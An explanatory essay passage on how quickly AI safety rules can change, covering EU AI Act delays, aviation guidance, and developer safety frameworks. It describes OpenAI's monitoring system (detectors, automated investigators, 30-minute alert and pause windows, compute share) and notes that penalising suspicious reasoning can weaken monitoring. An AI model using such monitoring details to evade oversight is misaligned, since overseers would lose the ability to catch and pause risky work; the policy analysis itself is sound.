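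A major reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. The Act mostly states goals, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and companies need standards to know how to meet them. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the European Commission's April 2025 deadline for finishing them. The delay spares companies from guessing, but it adds 16 months for the first group of systems, during which a model on a 28-day cycle could change 17 times. In the meantime, people affected by those systems have to rely on other laws.

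Aviation regulators have moved cautiously and mostly avoided the problem of frequent change. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and recommends introducing AI incrementally. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published detailed guidance in March 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works with them, but left out systems that learn during operation. The agency made its first formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025.

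With a fixed model, engineers know exactly which version is flying and can collect evidence about it for years. But a known weakness may stay in service until somebody approves the correction. Aviation can often accept this delay because an aircraft can fly without the AI function. Waiting for approval would be dangerous for a company that has to defend its computers against new attacks every week.

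One way to make a rule last is to set a safety goal without specifying the technology. A proposed American law, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require makers of autonomous trucks to present a safety case showing that the trucks are at least as safe as ones without automated driving. This goal would still make sense if the sensors or models changed, but regulators would need enough staff to examine each revised safety case. UL Standards & Engagement has an interest in the bill because it promotes its own standard as a way to meet the requirement.

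### Frameworks that developers can rewrite

AI companies can change their own safety frameworks much faster than governments can change laws. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published about five weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, reports that the company had already responded by isolating risky work more strictly and pausing some training for two weeks. Its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and use of models with tools. The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, and any use with tools for Astra.

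In OpenAI's monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. The system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

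These measures took effect before OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework, the document meant to govern them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it. But the old version did commit OpenAI to pausing development when a model reached the Critical level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

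The same freedom allows a company to weaken its rules. When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it added regular reports on risk but dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes stronger requirements for showing that safeguards are sufficient, but the same revision moved the risk of AI persuasion out of the framework and into other company policies.

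The 2025 revision also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. If every company had such a clause, one careless release could lead the others to lower their standards in turn, with each staying only slightly stricter than the least strict company.

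A framework also depends on the people who apply it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after the attack. OpenAI denies this, and outsiders have little way to check which account is right. A public regulator that closed a department would normally have to explain the closure to the legislature that funds it.

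### Slowness as a safeguard

Some defenders of slow rules would reply that rules should not be judged by how quickly they can change. Companies come under the most pressure to relax a safeguard when keeping it is expensive, for instance when a competitor is about to release a better model. If a pledge to pause were law, a company could not drop it by publishing a new version of its policy. It would have to persuade legislators in public to change the law, and opponents would have time to object. SUBSAFE works partly because a programme manager whose submarine is late cannot waive a requirement.

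This is a good argument for keeping some rules out of developers' hands, but slow procedures do not always prevent rules from being weakened. The EU postponed its duties through the ordinary legislative process, about eight months after the Commission proposed the change. Regulators can also relax their approach. *AI as health care*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the FDA reducing its oversight of tools whose recommendations clinicians can review independently. A rule that is slow to change may also preserve a safeguard that no longer works. A law that required OpenAI to keep its monitoring as it stood in June 2026 would have left out some of the activity that the company decided to monitor after the attack.

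A better arrangement would let developers tighten safeguards quickly but slow down any loosening. A developer could add a monitor the same day but would have to give public notice and get an outside body's consent before removing it. Offshore oil regulation already works partly this way, because operators must follow the measures in an accepted safety case. The outside body would need technical judgement, because a change that looks stricter, such as penalising a model for suspicious reasoning, can make monitoring less reliable.

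The reviewers would also have to work at the pace of releases. The 30-day review in the American AI Security Act is already too long for a model that is replaced after 28 days. Either the reviewers would approve a range of changes in advance, as the FDA does, or developers would have to replace their models less often.
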